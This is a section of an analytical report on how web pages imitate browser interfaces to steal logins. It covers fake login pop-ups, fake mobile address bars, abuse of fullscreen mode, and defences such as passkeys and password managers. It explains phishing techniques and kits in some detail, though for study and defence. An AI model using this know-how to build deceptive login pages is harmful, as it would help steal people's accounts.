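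Far better evidence comes from *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), which examined more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed during ordinary use. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, the share was a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Users therefore heeded most of the warnings about dangerous sites, and the gap between the two browsers suggested that a warning's design affected whether they heeded it. Certificate warnings also appear on legitimate sites with badly configured certificates, so the data couldn't show how many of the users who continued were right to do so.

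Google then redesigned its certificate warning. Felt and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Improving SSL Warnings* that they had failed to make a warning people would understand. But nearly 30% more of all users chose to stay safe when they saw the new version, which used visual cues to steer them towards the safe option. People can evidently act correctly without understanding why if the browser makes the safe choice easier. A passive indicator can't do this, because it affects what users do only through how they interpret it.

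Attackers also usually have little reason to imitate a warning, which is why Chromium's guide tells engineers to prefer negative indicators to positive ones. The guide notes an exception for technical support scams, which display fake warnings to frighten people into paying for worthless help.

The main weakness of these warnings is that they appear only if the browser has flagged the site. In tests cited by Alsharnouby and colleagues, the major browsers detected about 90% of phishing sites on average, and blocked more than 70% when the sites were brand new. The median phishing campaign lasted about 12 hours, so many victims would have arrived while detection was at its weakest. A newly registered site with a valid certificate and a drawing of a bank's login window may trigger no warning. People who have learned to expect one may then take its absence as a sign that the site is safe, as the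 trained participants in the 2006 picture-in-picture experiment seem to have done.

### Shorter addresses and the end of the padlock

Google tried once more to improve the passive display. In August 2020 it announced that Chrome 86 would show some users only the registrable domain, which is the part of the address that an organisation registers, such as google.com in accounts.google.com. Users could see the full address by moving the mouse over it. Hiding the rest was meant to stop deceptive subdomains and paths from fooling people.

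Google abandoned the trial in June 2021. Emily Stark, who worked on it, explained that it had not changed the relevant security metrics. The seven address designs she and her colleagues tested in their 2019 survey had made no significant difference either. A shorter address is easier to read, but the user still has to look at it and know which domain to expect.

In May 2023 Google announced that Chrome 117, due that September, would replace the padlock on desktop with an icon of two sliders, the usual symbol for settings. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google would remove it entirely. Google reported that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study correctly understood what the padlock meant, and that nearly all phishing sites now used encrypted connections. Chrome continued to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure", so users would still see a warning when something was wrong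 but would no longer see the padlock that people misread.

For a while, the change might make a padlock drawn by a page harder to judge, because people used to seeing padlocks may forget that their browser no longer uses one.

### Whether the line of death is worth keeping

Lawrence applies the line of death again in text/plain's *Security Surfaces* (2025), this time to the status bubble, the small box at the bottom left of the browser window that shows where a link leads. People who check links before clicking them rely on this box, but it appears below the line, so a page can paint a false copy. Lawrence argues that knowing which surfaces to distrust is critically important but unintuitive, because they are usually unmarked. He says "approximately no one has ever seen" the list of Google Chrome's security surfaces that Chromium's developers wrote about eight years earlier.

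Since December 2022, Lawrence's original essay has also directed readers to a blog post by Stark on the same subject. Stark had already gone further than Lawrence in her 2019 talk, when she asked whether it was time to give up entirely on URLs as a security mechanism for users. If people can't use the domain name, the most reliable thing above the line between the browser's interface and the page, teaching them where that line runs won't achieve much.

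Lawrence's account of the browser window still holds despite this objection, because it describes what a page can and can't draw, regardless of what users believe. A password prompt is easier to forge if an engineer puts it entirely inside the viewport. But the 2026 survey's results on position suggest that telling the public to rely on the line between the browser's interface and the page is poor advice.

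Harbach and Johnson conclude that designers should reduce their reliance on trusted interfaces. Password managers already do this for logins. They store the address each password belongs to and compare it with the current page's address, so users don't have to check or interpret the domain themselves. On a phishing site, a password manager will either warn the user or fail to supply the right password. Users can still bypass this protection by typing the password themselves, and may well do so if they assume the password manager is at fault.

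## Browser-in-the-browser login windows

Many websites let visitors log in with an account they already have at Google, Apple, Facebook or Microsoft. Clicking a "Sign in with..." button opens a small second window, where the visitor types the password. In a browser-in-the-browser (BitB) attack, the page draws an imitation of that window and sends the attacker whatever the visitor types into it.

### How the genuine pop-up works

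The design website Canva lets visitors log in with Google. When a visitor clicks the login button, Canva's page opens a new browser window at Google's address. The browser draws that window's frame and address bar, so the address shown is accurate. The visitor types a password into Google's page, and Google confirms the visitor's identity to Canva.

Many sites do this with a protocol called OAuth. As HotHardware's *BITB Phishing Technique Creates An Animated Window To Steal Your Passwords* explains, the separate window isolates the login, so the site that asked for it never receives the password. The same-origin policy enforces this, so Canva's scripts can open the window but can't read a Google page inside it.

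Signing in to Canva through Google's pop-up window is much safer than typing a Google password into Canva's own page, but it also teaches people that a password request in a small floating window is normal. They expect the window because it appears just after they click a button, and the site behind it has no reason to look like Google's. The only thing left to check is the address at the top of the small window, which security advice has long told people to check.

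### The 2022 imitation

In March 2022 a security researcher who calls himself mr.d0x set out to make the advice "Check the URL" less reliable. Segurança Informática's *Browser In The Browser (BITB) Attack* (2022) reproduces his article, which describes a box styled to look like a Google Chrome pop-up, with a title bar, a picture of a padlock and an address that is only text. Inside the box, a frame (an area where one web page displays another) loads a login form from the attacker's server. The box opens when the visitor clicks the login button, and the visitor can drag it around the page.

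Hovering over the login button before clicking it doesn't help either. The browser's own status bubble shows the address written into the link, which can be Google's real one. When the visitor clicks, a script cancels the link and opens the fake window instead.

mr.d0x released versions for Windows and Mac, each in light and dark colours. Judging by the 2007 picture-in-picture experiment, matching the colours may not have mattered much.

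His box was technically less ambitious than the fake Internet Explorer of 2007, which had forged certificate details and a fake phishing filter, but a login pop-up was a better thing to imitate. It has no tabs or menus for a curious visitor to try. In the 2007 attack, someone who followed a link to a bank might have wondered why a second browser window had opened in front of an unfamiliar site. People expect a login pop-up to open in a second window, and its address is supposed to differ from that of the page behind it.

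BitB has the same main limits as the older attack. The visitor still has to reach a page the attacker controls, as mr.d0x acknowledged, and the fake window still can't leave the viewport. The first version also had smaller flaws. Tom's Guide's *This 'browser in browser' attack will steal your passwords* compared his fake Facebook window with a real one and noted that only the real one scrolled.

### Early use by state-backed groups and account thieves

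On 30 March 2022, about two weeks after mr.d0x's article, Google's *Tracking cyber activity in Eastern Europe* described how Ghostwriter, a Belarusian hacking group, was using the technique. The group hosted its phishing pages on hacked websites and drew a login window over them that appeared to belong to passport.i.ua, a Ukrainian login page. Passwords typed into the window went to a domain the attackers controlled. The security company Kaspersky claims in *Browser-in-the-browser attacks* (March 2026) that nobody was using the technique in real attacks in 2022, but Google's report contradicts this.

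Google added that it had previously seen several government-backed groups use the technique, though it didn't name them or give dates. So mr.d0x named the attack and made it easy to copy, but he was probably not the first to use this kind of fake window.

Thieves also used this technique to steal accounts on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. In early 2024, *Week 9*, a bulletin from Switzerland's cyber security agency (NCSC), warned players of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 about scammers who posed as female players. The scammers asked people to vote for their team on a website that displayed a fake Steam window for entering a username and password.

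Silent Push's *New Phishing Campaign Uses Browser-in-the-Browser Attacks* (March 2025) describes a campaign that offered free in-game items in the name of Navi, a professional esports team. The security company thought the thieves probably meant to resell the Steam accounts they stole, since accounts with many games can sell for tens of thousands of dollars. It found hundreds of sites with the same page title, most of them suspicious, but said it was still rare to catch attackers using the browser-in-the-browser technique.

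### Ready-made kits

BitB became easier to use once criminals could get it as part of a kit. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Sneaky 2FA, a phishing kit supplied through a Telegram bot, now included fake browser windows. Push Security's *Analyzing the latest Sneaky2FA Browser-in-the-Browser phishing page* describes an example in which the visitor saw what looked like a document viewer and had to "Sign in with Microsoft" to read the file. The fake window matched the visitor's operating system and browser, so someone using Safari on a Mac saw a Safari window.

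The login form inside the window was also more dangerous than a simple copy because it used a reverse proxy, a server that relays messages between the visitor and Microsoft. The visitor really logs in, and any one-time code passes through the attacker's server. The attacker keeps the session data, which Microsoft uses to recognise a browser that has already logged in, and can then use the account without logging in again.

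The kit is also designed to keep its pages off the blocklists that browsers use for full-page warnings. Visitors must pass a bot check before the page loads, which keeps out many automated scanners. The kit sends visitors who don't meet the attacker's conditions to a harmless Wikibooks page. The kit's domains often last only days or weeks.

Another kit, Raccoon0365, had also announced a BitB feature. ThaiCERT's *Sneaky2FA Attack Toolkit Upgrades Browser-in-the-Browser Techniques to Steal Microsoft 365 Accounts* notes that Microsoft and Cloudflare have since acted against Raccoon0365's campaigns. Push Security cautioned that proxy pages without a fake window remained far more common.

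### Facebook, recruiters and free AI subscriptions

Facebook accounts became a frequent target in the second half of 2025, according to Trellix's *The Unfriending Truth* (January 2026), covered in SiliconANGLE's *Trellix warns of advanced Facebook phishing using browser-in-the-browser attacks* (2026). Victims received an email, supposedly from a law firm, about a video that infringed copyright. The link led to a fake CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots, and then to a fake login window showing Facebook's real address.

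Other attackers posed as recruiters. *Jobseekers exploited in fake recruiter phishing campaigns* (López, 2025) reports that the login company Okta traced 143 domains to a campaign that offered jobs at firms such as Meta and Puma and asked applicants to log in with Facebook. After taking the password, the attackers made the page appear to hang.

The fake recruiters later went after company accounts too. CTM360's *RecruitTrap* counted more than 3,000 phishing URLs in two months that imitated recruiters at over 50 organisations. The campaign mostly targeted marketing staff, filtered for corporate email addresses and relayed the second step of the login. Intel 471 found a recruiter phishing kit whose operators could get past that second step by changing the page while a victim was using it.

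In September 2026 the security company Malwarebytes found a website offering free subscriptions to Claude Max, a paid version of Anthropic's AI assistant. According to Help Net Security's *Fake Claude Max giveaway tricks users into handing over their Google account* (2026), the site seemed to offer several ways to log in, but visitors could proceed only with Google. The Apple button showed a message saying that the method was temporarily unavailable. The email box opened the fake Google window regardless of what the visitor typed.

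The site's operator had to build very little, because a single line of code loaded the malicious part from an outside service. The service came with installation instructions, and comments in the code called the target "the victim". Stefan Dasic, who analysed it, concluded that it was a maintained product made for use in many campaigns. On 7 October, *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported further sites that used the names of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Muse to steal advertising accounts and login codes.

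Most of these reports come from companies that sell phishing protection. The companies count domains and URLs, not victims, and one group can use thousands of disposable addresses. The reports are good evidence that BitB has become easier to obtain, but they don't show how often it succeeds or whether it fools more people than an ordinary fake login page.

### Reading the address and dragging the window

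Reading the address in the small window is useless, because the attacker wrote it, and may even mislead careful people. Help Net Security's *New Browser-in-the-Browser phishing uses fake login popups to steal Microsoft 365 credentials* covers a June 2026 campaign in which the fake window showed a long address built to resemble a real OAuth login. Someone who knew what such addresses look like would have had more reason to trust the window.

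The real address bar is still accurate, but it shows only the site the visitor started from. Someone who has just heard from a recruiter may not know which address to expect there.

Dragging the window is a much better test. In *BITB*, the page that accompanies his templates, mrd0x advises trying to drag it past the edge of the browser, which only a real pop-up can cross. If the browser fills the screen, dragging sideways may be inconclusive, because a fake window cut off at the edge can look like a real one sliding out of view. Dragging upwards is better, since only a real pop-up can cover the browser's address bar.

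López also suggests testing the login by minimising the browser window behind it, since a fake pop-up disappears with the page while a real one stays on the screen. The SANS Internet Storm Center adds that a fake window has no icon of its own on the taskbar.

Tests that stay within the page are less reliable. Silent Push told users that fake windows can't be maximised, but Mimecast's *Browser-in-the-Browser (BitB) Phishing Campaign* describes one with a working maximise button, which made the box wider. Its close button also worked, although the window came back after a second and a half. The fake Google window in the Claude giveaway could also move around within the page.

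The drag test also can't be used when there is no window to drag. Help Net Security's *Bogus recruiters go after high-value corporate credentials on mobile* (2026) reports that, on phones, one recruiter kit replaces the pop-up with a fake full-screen login page. Even on a computer, the test protects only people suspicious enough to try it, and they have little reason to suspect a login window that appears when they expect one.

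mr.d0x also recommends a browser extension that warns about embedded frames. This catches his own design, but many honest pages use frames for things like videos and payment forms, so users would see a lot of false alarms. An attacker can also put the login form directly in the page, without a frame.

### Password managers and one-time codes

The address shown in the fake window doesn't affect a password manager. Neither the attacker's page nor the frame inside it comes from Google's origin, so the manager won't offer to fill a Google password there. Kaspersky tells users that the manager offers a password only on sites they have saved, so a missing offer means something is wrong.

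The first half of the rule is more useful than the second, because a password manager also offers no password when the user never saved one for that site or when a company has moved its login page to a new domain. People who have seen this happen on legitimate sites may enter the password by hand. A page can also draw a copy of the password manager's prompt.

One-time codes protect against some of these campaigns. Trellix calls two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, the most effective defence and says it prevents a takeover even after a BitB attack has captured the password. That is reasonable advice against the kits López studied, which collected passwords and did not capture sessions, but it is wrong for Sneaky 2FA and the RecruitTrap campaign, which relay the second step while the victim is logging in. Kaspersky prefers codes from an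 authenticator app to text messages, but this doesn't solve the problem because a victim can type either kind into the fake window.

### Passkeys and their fallbacks

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in a password manager. To log someone in, the website sends a random challenge, which the user's device signs with the private key. The website then checks the signature with the public key.

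A passkey is an origin-bound credential. Each passkey belongs to a domain, and the browser refuses requests for it from pages on other domains. A page on the attacker's domain can't obtain a signature from a Google passkey, however closely it imitates Google's window. The signed response also covers the origin of the page that made the request, so if the attacker got the user to create a passkey for the fake site, Google would reject the response. The user doesn't have to notice the fake, and there is no code to read out or type into the wrong place.

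The weak point of an account with a passkey is usually its other login methods. Services often keep a password and code available for people who have lost their device or are using someone else's computer. Push Security reports that attackers get around phishing-resistant logins with downgrade attacks, which steer the victim to a weaker method. A fake page can leave out the passkey option or claim that it isn't working, much as the Claude giveaway did with its Apple button. The victim then types a password and code instead of using the passkey.

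López therefore recommends adopting passkeys or similar methods and also turning off text-message and voice codes. A company can require this of its staff if it has a safe way to help those who lose their devices, but a consumer service with millions of users will find it harder.

Kaspersky also suggests that a passkey login option can be a sign of a genuine site. This is poor evidence, because any page can draw a passkey button, although a fake site can't complete a login with a passkey that belongs to the real one.

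### Login dialogs drawn by the browser

Browsers can also replace the pop-up. With Federated Credential Management (FedCM), a website asks the browser to handle a "Sign in with..." request. The browser gets the user's account details from the identity provider, such as Google, and shows them in a dialog that it draws itself. The user chooses an account, and the provider issues a token that identifies the user to the website. Users who are already logged in to the provider normally don't have to type a password.

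A page can draw a copy of this dialog, but clicking it doesn't give the attacker a token or a password. The copy becomes dangerous when it leads to a second fake window that asks for the password. In a real login, a user who isn't logged in to the provider may also see a password window at that stage, so the fake request won't necessarily look strange.

FedCM would protect people better if they treated any password request after a "Sign in with..." button as a warning sign. That is unlikely while many websites still use ordinary pop-ups, and an attacker's website can always imitate those pop-ups.

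### Fake windows that don't ask for a login

All these defences protect a login, but some fake windows don't ask for one. TechRadar's *Beware — these new phishing attacks use a convincing fake Adobe Reader pages* describes a campaign, found by the security company Huntress, in which a fake browser window showed a blurred document and told visitors to update Adobe's PDF reader. The download was ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote support program that the attackers had set up to give themselves control of the computer. A password manager or passkey could not have stopped the attack, because the victims never typed a password.

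## Fake address bars on phones

A computer user can expose a fake login window by dragging it past the edge of the browser. Phone browsers usually show one page at a time, with no separate windows to drag, so the address bar matters even more. But many phone browsers hide the bar as the user scrolls down, to make room for the page. The page then fills nearly the whole screen and can draw a fake address bar where the real one was.

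### Small screens and long addresses

In *iPhish*, Niu, Hsu and Chen examined the browsers on the iPhone and two Nintendo game consoles in 2008. The iPhone's screen was 320 by 480 pixels, and Safari's address bar was 60 pixels high. The bar scrolled away with the page, and a script could scroll it away as soon as the page loaded. The mobile sites of Bank of America, Amazon and Facebook all did this, so a missing address bar was no reason for suspicion.

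When the bar was visible, it was often too short to show the whole address. An attacker who owned phishydomain.com could put "bankofamerica.com" at the front as a subdomain. The researchers estimated that about seven extra letters before the bank's name would push the attacker's domain out of sight.

Because typing on the small screen was a nuisance, email links were also more tempting. Five participants in the experiment said they wouldn't usually follow such links on a computer but found typing addresses on the iPhone "annoying".

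### The 2008 experiment

The experiment had 37 participants, 20 of them from a graduate course in computer security. They played a Bank of America customer and followed links in emails, first on a laptop and then on an iPhone. They had instructions to skip any task that would put the account at risk.

One of the study's iPhone pages scrolled the real address bar out of view and showed a fake one with the bank's address and a padlock. Whenever the user tried to scroll, a script moved the page back to the fake bar. Only one of the 37 participants spotted the fake, after noticing that its padlock didn't look quite right. The others blamed the odd scrolling on a fault in the iPhone.

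However, 17 of the 20 experts identified all the phishing sites, so most of them must have had other reasons for suspicion. The researchers couldn't suppress certificate warnings on the iPhone, and the experts refused to continue when they saw a warning or noticed an unencrypted connection. One expert said he would have fallen for the fake bar if the earlier phishing sites hadn't made him suspicious. The experiment shows that experts can overlook a fake address bar, but not that the bar alone would be enough to make them enter their passwords.

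In *Phishing on Mobile Devices* (2011), Felt and Wagner made the fake address bar harder to detect. Their script scrolled the page by a fixed distance instead of to a fixed position, so the screen didn't lurch. They also sent an almost empty page first, which loaded too quickly for anyone to read the real address, and then filled in the visible content.

### The inception bar

In April 2019 the developer Jim Fisher demonstrated a smoother version for Google Chrome on phones, which he called the inception bar (Fisher, 2019). His page was at jameshfisher.com but appeared to be at hsbc.com.

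The attack starts when the visitor scrolls down. Chrome hides its address bar, and the page fills the freed space with a picture of Chrome's address bar as it appears on HSBC's website.

Scrolling up would normally bring the real bar back. To prevent this, the page moves all its content into an inner area that scrolls separately, which Fisher calls a "scroll jail". Scrolling up then moves only the content of that area, not the page itself, so Chrome doesn't bring back its bar.

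Chrome would still show the real address bar again if the visitor scrolled to the very top of the inner area, so Fisher added a tall block of empty space there. If the visitor scrolls into this space, the page sends them back down to the start of the text, which looks like a page refresh. The visitor can otherwise scroll normally, so the attack lacks the obvious fault that annoyed people in 2008.

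Fisher's fake bar was only a screenshot, but he pointed out that an attacker could match it to the visitor's browser and make it respond to taps. If a suspicious visitor typed "gmail.com" into it, the attacker could try again with a copy of Gmail. Fisher didn't test the page on other people, though he caught himself using the fake bar by accident.

### Exposing the fake bar

The best time to check the address is while the page is loading, before scrolling. For users who had already scrolled, 9to5Google recommended locking and unlocking the phone, which should make Chrome show its real address bar alongside the fake one. The Back button was less reliable because websites could override it.

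An AI agent would also have to take one of these steps, because a screenshot taken while the real bar is hidden shows only the fake one.

Google hadn't commented when Tom's Guide published *Chrome for Android Hack Traps You in Fake Browser*. Fisher said the attack didn't affect Firefox or other mobile browsers, according to PortSwigger's *Potential phishing technique compared to Inception's dream within a dream*. A user called csheany nevertheless filed a report, *"Inception bar" phishing*, asking Mozilla to look into it. A developer opened Fisher's page in Firefox for Android and found that the real bar came back as soon as the fake one appeared. After more scrolling, the real bar was still either visible or easy to bring back, so Mozilla closed the report as invalid.

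Firefox also hid its address bar during scrolling, so a browser can save space this way without letting a page keep the bar hidden. But these tests date from 2019, so they don't show whether Fisher's page would still trap someone in the versions of Google Chrome or Safari used in 2026.

Some phone browsers now offer an address bar at the bottom of the screen. This changes where an attacker has to draw the fake bar, but it wouldn't stop the attack if the page could still take over the real bar's space and keep it. An attacker who guessed the position wrongly might reveal the fake.

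### How many browsers hid the bar

*An Empirical Evaluation of Security Indicators in Mobile Web Browsers* (Amrutkar, Traynor and van Oorschot, February 2012) compared ten phone browsers and two tablet browsers with the W3C's rules for displaying security information. Desktop browsers followed most of the rules, but mobile browsers often broke them. Most phone browsers hid the address bar once the user started interacting with the page. The researchers thought this was why many had moved the padlock to the title bar.

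Safari on the iPhone and iPad gave users no way to view a trusted site's certificate. Android's browser put each site's icon beside the padlock, so a site could use a picture of a padlock as its icon and look more secure than it was. The researchers tested the browsers without human participants, and argued that even experts couldn't get enough information from these browsers to make sound decisions.

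In an announcement from Georgia Tech, Amrutkar cited research finding that mobile users were three times more likely than computer users to visit phishing sites. She said missing indicators probably didn't explain the whole difference.

Luo, Starov and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight*, automated this kind of testing. Their software installed 2,324 versions of 128 Android browsers, released between 2011 and 2016, and opened test pages in each. It then examined the screen to find out, for example, whether the address bar was still visible. Of these versions, 98.6% failed at least one of the 27 tests, and half failed more than 12. The tests also covered problems unrelated to the address bar, such as taps that reached a hidden button, so the results for individual tests are more useful here:

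| Weakness | Share of 2016 versions affected |
|---|---|
| Hid the address bar when the user scrolled | 68.66% |
| Displayed addresses with many subdomains in a way an attacker could exploit | 93.20% |

These figures count browser versions rather than users, so a version of Google Chrome, which had more than a billion installations, counts the same as a version of a browser with a few hundred.

The average number of failed tests rose and fell over the years, ranging from 11.5 to 13.4, although the paper's abstract also claims that the average mobile browser was becoming less secure every year. Firefox improved after 2013, while Google Chrome and Opera got worse. The share of versions that hid the address bar during scrolling fell from 76.03% in 2015 to 68.66% in 2016.

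Shark Browser, which had fewer than 1,000 installations, always showed the address and passed every address bar test. Other browsers tried safer designs but later dropped them. The ASUS browser temporarily stopped hiding the bar on long pages. Dolphin briefly shortened long addresses to the registrable domain, then went back to showing the left end, where an attacker can put a bank's name.

### Web pages inside other apps

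Some apps display web pages themselves instead of opening the phone's browser. They can do this with a component called a WebView, which has no address bar unless the app draws one. In Felt and Wagner's example, the shopping app Groupon drew its own bar labelled "Twitter Connect" above Twitter's login page.

Felt and Wagner examined 50 popular free Android apps and 50 popular free iOS apps. They found embedded pages from password-protected sites in 38% of the iOS apps and 8% of the Android apps. The iOS apps used these pages for sharing on social networks, and people had to log in again in each app because the apps didn't share login data. People therefore learned to type the same password into many apps without seeing an address. The apps date from 2010 and 2011, so the figures don't show how common embedded logins are today.

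A malicious app can record whatever the user types into an embedded page. Its developer has more power than the web attacker assumed so far, who controls only pages. But an honest app can also lead the user to a phishing page if it embeds a page that links to one. An app could display the address above the page, but the user would have to trust the app to show the correct address.

Felt and Wagner described 15 attacks involving apps and websites and judged that 13 could succeed without the user noticing, but they didn't test the attacks on users. The 13 include some that a user could notice by doing something unusual, such as trying the bookmarks button before logging in. In one attack, a malicious Android app placed its own login screen over a real app's, a method that researchers have since tried on AI agents.

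### Bugs that change the real address bar

In Fisher's attack, the false address is part of the page, and the browser is working as intended. An address bar spoofing bug, by contrast, is a programming error that makes the browser's own bar show the wrong address, so looking for the real bar doesn't help.

Rapid7's *CVE-2019-13708* documents a bug of this kind in Google Chrome on iOS. A specially made page could change what the address bar displayed until Google fixed the error in version 78. In October 2020, Rapid7 and the researcher Rafay Baloch disclosed more bugs in seven mobile browsers, including Safari and Opera, according to Dark Reading's *7 Mobile Browsers Vulnerable to Address-Bar Spoofing* (2020). Users can protect themselves from a known bug by installing the update that fixes it, but preventing Fisher's attack may require changing the browser's design.

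Tenable's *CVE-2022-3660* describes a flaw in Chrome's fullscreen mode on Android that let a page hide the contents of the address bar. Chromium's developers rated it a medium-severity security bug and fixed it in version 107. Chrome hides the bar during scrolling by design, although this also leaves the user without a visible address.

### Keeping some space for the browser

Niu and colleagues wanted Apple to make the address bar permanent and to show the domain when the full address didn't fit. As a compromise, Fisher suggested that Chrome keep a thin strip at the top of the screen to show that the real bar was collapsed, perhaps with the shadow of an almost hidden bar. The page couldn't draw in this strip but could still draw a complete fake bar just below it, so users would have to know what the strip meant.

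Felt and Wagner also considered a small permanent display of the domain. They objected that it would take up scarce screen space and that people ignore security indicators. It also wouldn't break users' habit of typing passwords into embedded login forms, so they urged companies to stop using those forms.

Another approach is to give users a gesture that always brings up a genuine login screen. Felt and Wagner discuss a proposal called SpoofKiller, in which the user presses the phone's Home button before logging in and the operating system then displays a standard login screen. Users would have to remember to press the button every time, and apps and websites would have to support the system. On textslashplain, Lawrence describes Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows as an earlier gesture of this kind. He says such gestures tend to confuse users and designers often remove them.

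Lawrence had seen the risk of lacking a reliable gesture when Microsoft designed a version of Internet Explorer for Windows 8 that hid most of its interface. He asked for a permanent badge in the corner of the screen showing a padlock and the site's origin, but his colleagues overruled him. A security tester at Microsoft built a copy of PayPal's site that intercepted the gestures for revealing the browser's controls and showed fake ones instead. A gesture is therefore useful only if a page can't intercept it. Pages can't intercept locking and unlocking the phone, but when Fisher built his page, they could intercept scrolling up in Google Chrome.

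## Fullscreen, pointer lock and kiosk mode

Fisher had to trick a phone's browser into keeping its address bar hidden, but a page on a computer can request the whole screen through a feature that browsers provide for videos, games and presentations. It can also request control of the mouse pointer and some of the keyboard.

### How a page fills the screen

Under WHATWG's *Fullscreen API* standard, a page can go fullscreen only after the user does something on it, such as clicking or pressing a key. Each request uses up that action, so the page needs a new one before it can make another request. A frame from another site, such as an advertisement, also needs permission from the page that contains it. When the browser grants the request, it can enlarge the viewport to fill the display, which hides the tabs and address bar.

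The Fullscreen standard recommends that browsers make users aware when something is displayed fullscreen, for example with an overlay, and give them a way to exit that always works. These measures are meant to prevent a site from imitating the browser or even the operating system. But they are only recommendations, and the standard doesn't set a minimum time for displaying the notice.

Fullscreen notices differ between browsers. SquareX's *Fullscreen BitM*, a 2025 report by a company that sells browser security software, found Firefox's notice the clearest because it named the site that had gone fullscreen. That notice disappeared after about four seconds. Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge also displayed a message, while Safari showed only a brief swipe animation. An AI agent that takes its screenshot after the notice disappears will not see it.

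Pressing Esc normally ends fullscreen mode. Quan (2017) explained in a discussion of the standard that Firefox and Safari users could move the pointer to the top of the screen to find out that they were in fullscreen and how to leave.

The click that lets a page go fullscreen doesn't show that the user wanted fullscreen. SquareX points out that any click is enough, so an attacker can label the button "Log in".

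### The bank link of 2012

In October 2012 the programmer Feross Aboukhadijeh published a demonstration, which he describes in *HTML5 Fullscreen API Attack* (2012). His page contained a link to Bank of America that showed the bank's real address when the visitor hovered over it. Login buttons made by mr.d0x later used the same trick.

Clicking the link made the page go fullscreen. The page then displayed a picture of the bank's website inside a picture of a browser, with the bank's address and a green padlock. It also drew parts of the desktop around the browser, such as the Mac's menu bar. Aboukhadijeh had prepared screenshots of three browsers on Windows, Mac and Ubuntu, and the page displayed the ones that matched the visitor's computer.

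A fake browser window shown in fullscreen avoids the two main weaknesses of a picture-in-picture attack. The real address bar is no longer visible above the fake one, and dragging the fake window to the edge of the viewport no longer exposes it, because the viewport covers the whole display. However, fullscreen mode ends when the browser leaves the page, so the attacker has to imitate every later step within the same page.

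Aboukhadijeh noted that the clock in the picture would almost certainly be wrong and that the visitor's bookmarks might be missing. Google Chrome on the Mac also played a one-second animation when it went fullscreen. He expected most people to miss such details and guessed that at least 10% of web users would fall for the attack, but he didn't test this. The 2007 picture-in-picture experiment, in which mismatched colours made no difference, gives his guess some support.

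A reader reminded him that in 2004 Microsoft had stopped Internet Explorer from opening pop-up windows without bars, like those the Dartmouth group had used. The Fullscreen API gave pages even more room to draw a fake browser interface.

### Asking first, blocking typing or leaving a sign

The demonstration started an argument on a W3C mailing list. Carr (2012), who worked at Intel, wanted browsers to get the user's approval before going fullscreen. He also wanted the standard to require a notice instead of recommending one.

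Apple's Stachowiak (2012) opposed asking users to approve fullscreen. He argued that fullscreen is nearly always harmless, so a prompt would mostly train people to click OK. A permission prompt can make sense for location, because people understand what it means for a site to know where they are, but they are unlikely to understand that a fullscreen page could imitate their desktop.

Stachowiak thought the best defence was to stop pages from receiving typed letters and numbers in fullscreen mode, so that a visitor to a fake bank couldn't type a password. Aboukhadijeh (2012) similarly proposed allowing only the space bar, the arrow keys and perhaps a few others by default. When he built his demonstration, Safari already seemed to block typing. Firefox and Google Chrome allowed typing without a warning, although Mozilla's documentation still described one. Stachowiak conceded that blocking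 the keyboard would do little on a touchscreen, where a page can draw its own keyboard.

His second choice was a sign that appeared whenever the user moved the mouse, pressed a key or tapped the screen. Ideally it would name the site and cover the area where an attacker would draw a fake address bar. This would suit videos, which people mostly watch without touching anything, but he thought it might distract people playing a game or editing a document.

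The Dartmouth group's randomly changing window borders would have had the same problem, because any sign of this kind takes up some of the screen that the page asked for. Line of Trust's *Systematization and Project Roadmap* (2017), by students at the University of Virginia, notes that the borders and their reference window would have to stay visible even in fullscreen mode.

The standard never adopted Carr's "must" and still only recommends a notice. The proposal to block typing also failed, as SquareX's attack shows.

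### SquareX's attack and Apple's answer

SquareX combined fullscreen mode with a technique called browser-in-the-middle (BitM). A BitM page displays a live view of a second browser running on the attacker's computer. That browser has the real login page open, rather than a copy, and receives the visitor's clicks and keystrokes.

In SquareX's example, a fake Google advertisement leads to an imitation of the design service Figma. Clicking "Log in" opens the remote browser in fullscreen, showing Figma's real login page. The login succeeds, so nothing seems wrong, and the visitor may then open other accounts in new tabs while the attacker watches. Without fullscreen, the attacker's address would remain visible in the window behind.

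The address bar in this attack shows the correct address and belongs to a working browser, but not the visitor's own. As with other fake login windows, the visitor's password manager should not offer the Figma password, but a one-time code would not protect the visitor.

SquareX considered Safari users the most exposed because Safari displayed no message. Aboukhadijeh had made the same complaint in 2012, when he found that Safari played a half-second animation and then gave no sign of being in fullscreen mode. According to TechRadar's *This worrying Apple Safari security bug could leave users wide open to cyberattacks*, SquareX reported the problem to Apple and said Apple decided not to pursue it because it considered the animation sufficient.

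CyberInsider's *Apple Safari users vulnerable to stealthy browser attacks* describes the problem as a design oversight, not a flaw in Safari's code. A written notice would be an easy improvement, though SquareX's description of Firefox suggests that many people would miss it. In *Safari Vulnerability Enables Attackers to Steal Credentials with Fullscreen BitM Attacks* (2025), republished by Security Boulevard, SquareX also claims to have seen multiple cases of attackers using fullscreen this way. The report itself demonstrates the attack but does not count victims or test how many people notice the animation.

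### Hiding the notice

Even when a browser displays a notice, a page can make it hard to see. Lawrence's *Attack Techniques Fullscreen Abuse* (text/plain, 2023) describes scam pages that place a black box with their own text near the top centre of the screen, where the browser's notice appears, so that the notice looks like part of the clutter. SquareX adds that a page can use colours similar to the notice's.

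Researchers have also repeatedly reported bugs that let something cover Google Chrome's fullscreen notice. The *Chrome Fullscreen Security FAQ* explains why Chromium's developers give these reports a low priority. They don't treat partly covering the notice as a security problem, and they rate covering it completely as low severity at most. They argue that malicious sites already succeed without such bugs, so fixing them one at a time would protect few people. They plan to improve the notice and to make sure the browser's own interface is visible at sensitive moments.

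These priorities are reasonable, because a page that controls every pixel can confuse people without covering anything. For the same reason, the notice is a weak defence even when it works. Hamish Willee, who took part in a recent discussion of the standard, recalled missing the notice when fullscreen was new. Willee didn't know about the Esc key and kept getting stuck in fullscreen mode for a couple of weeks.

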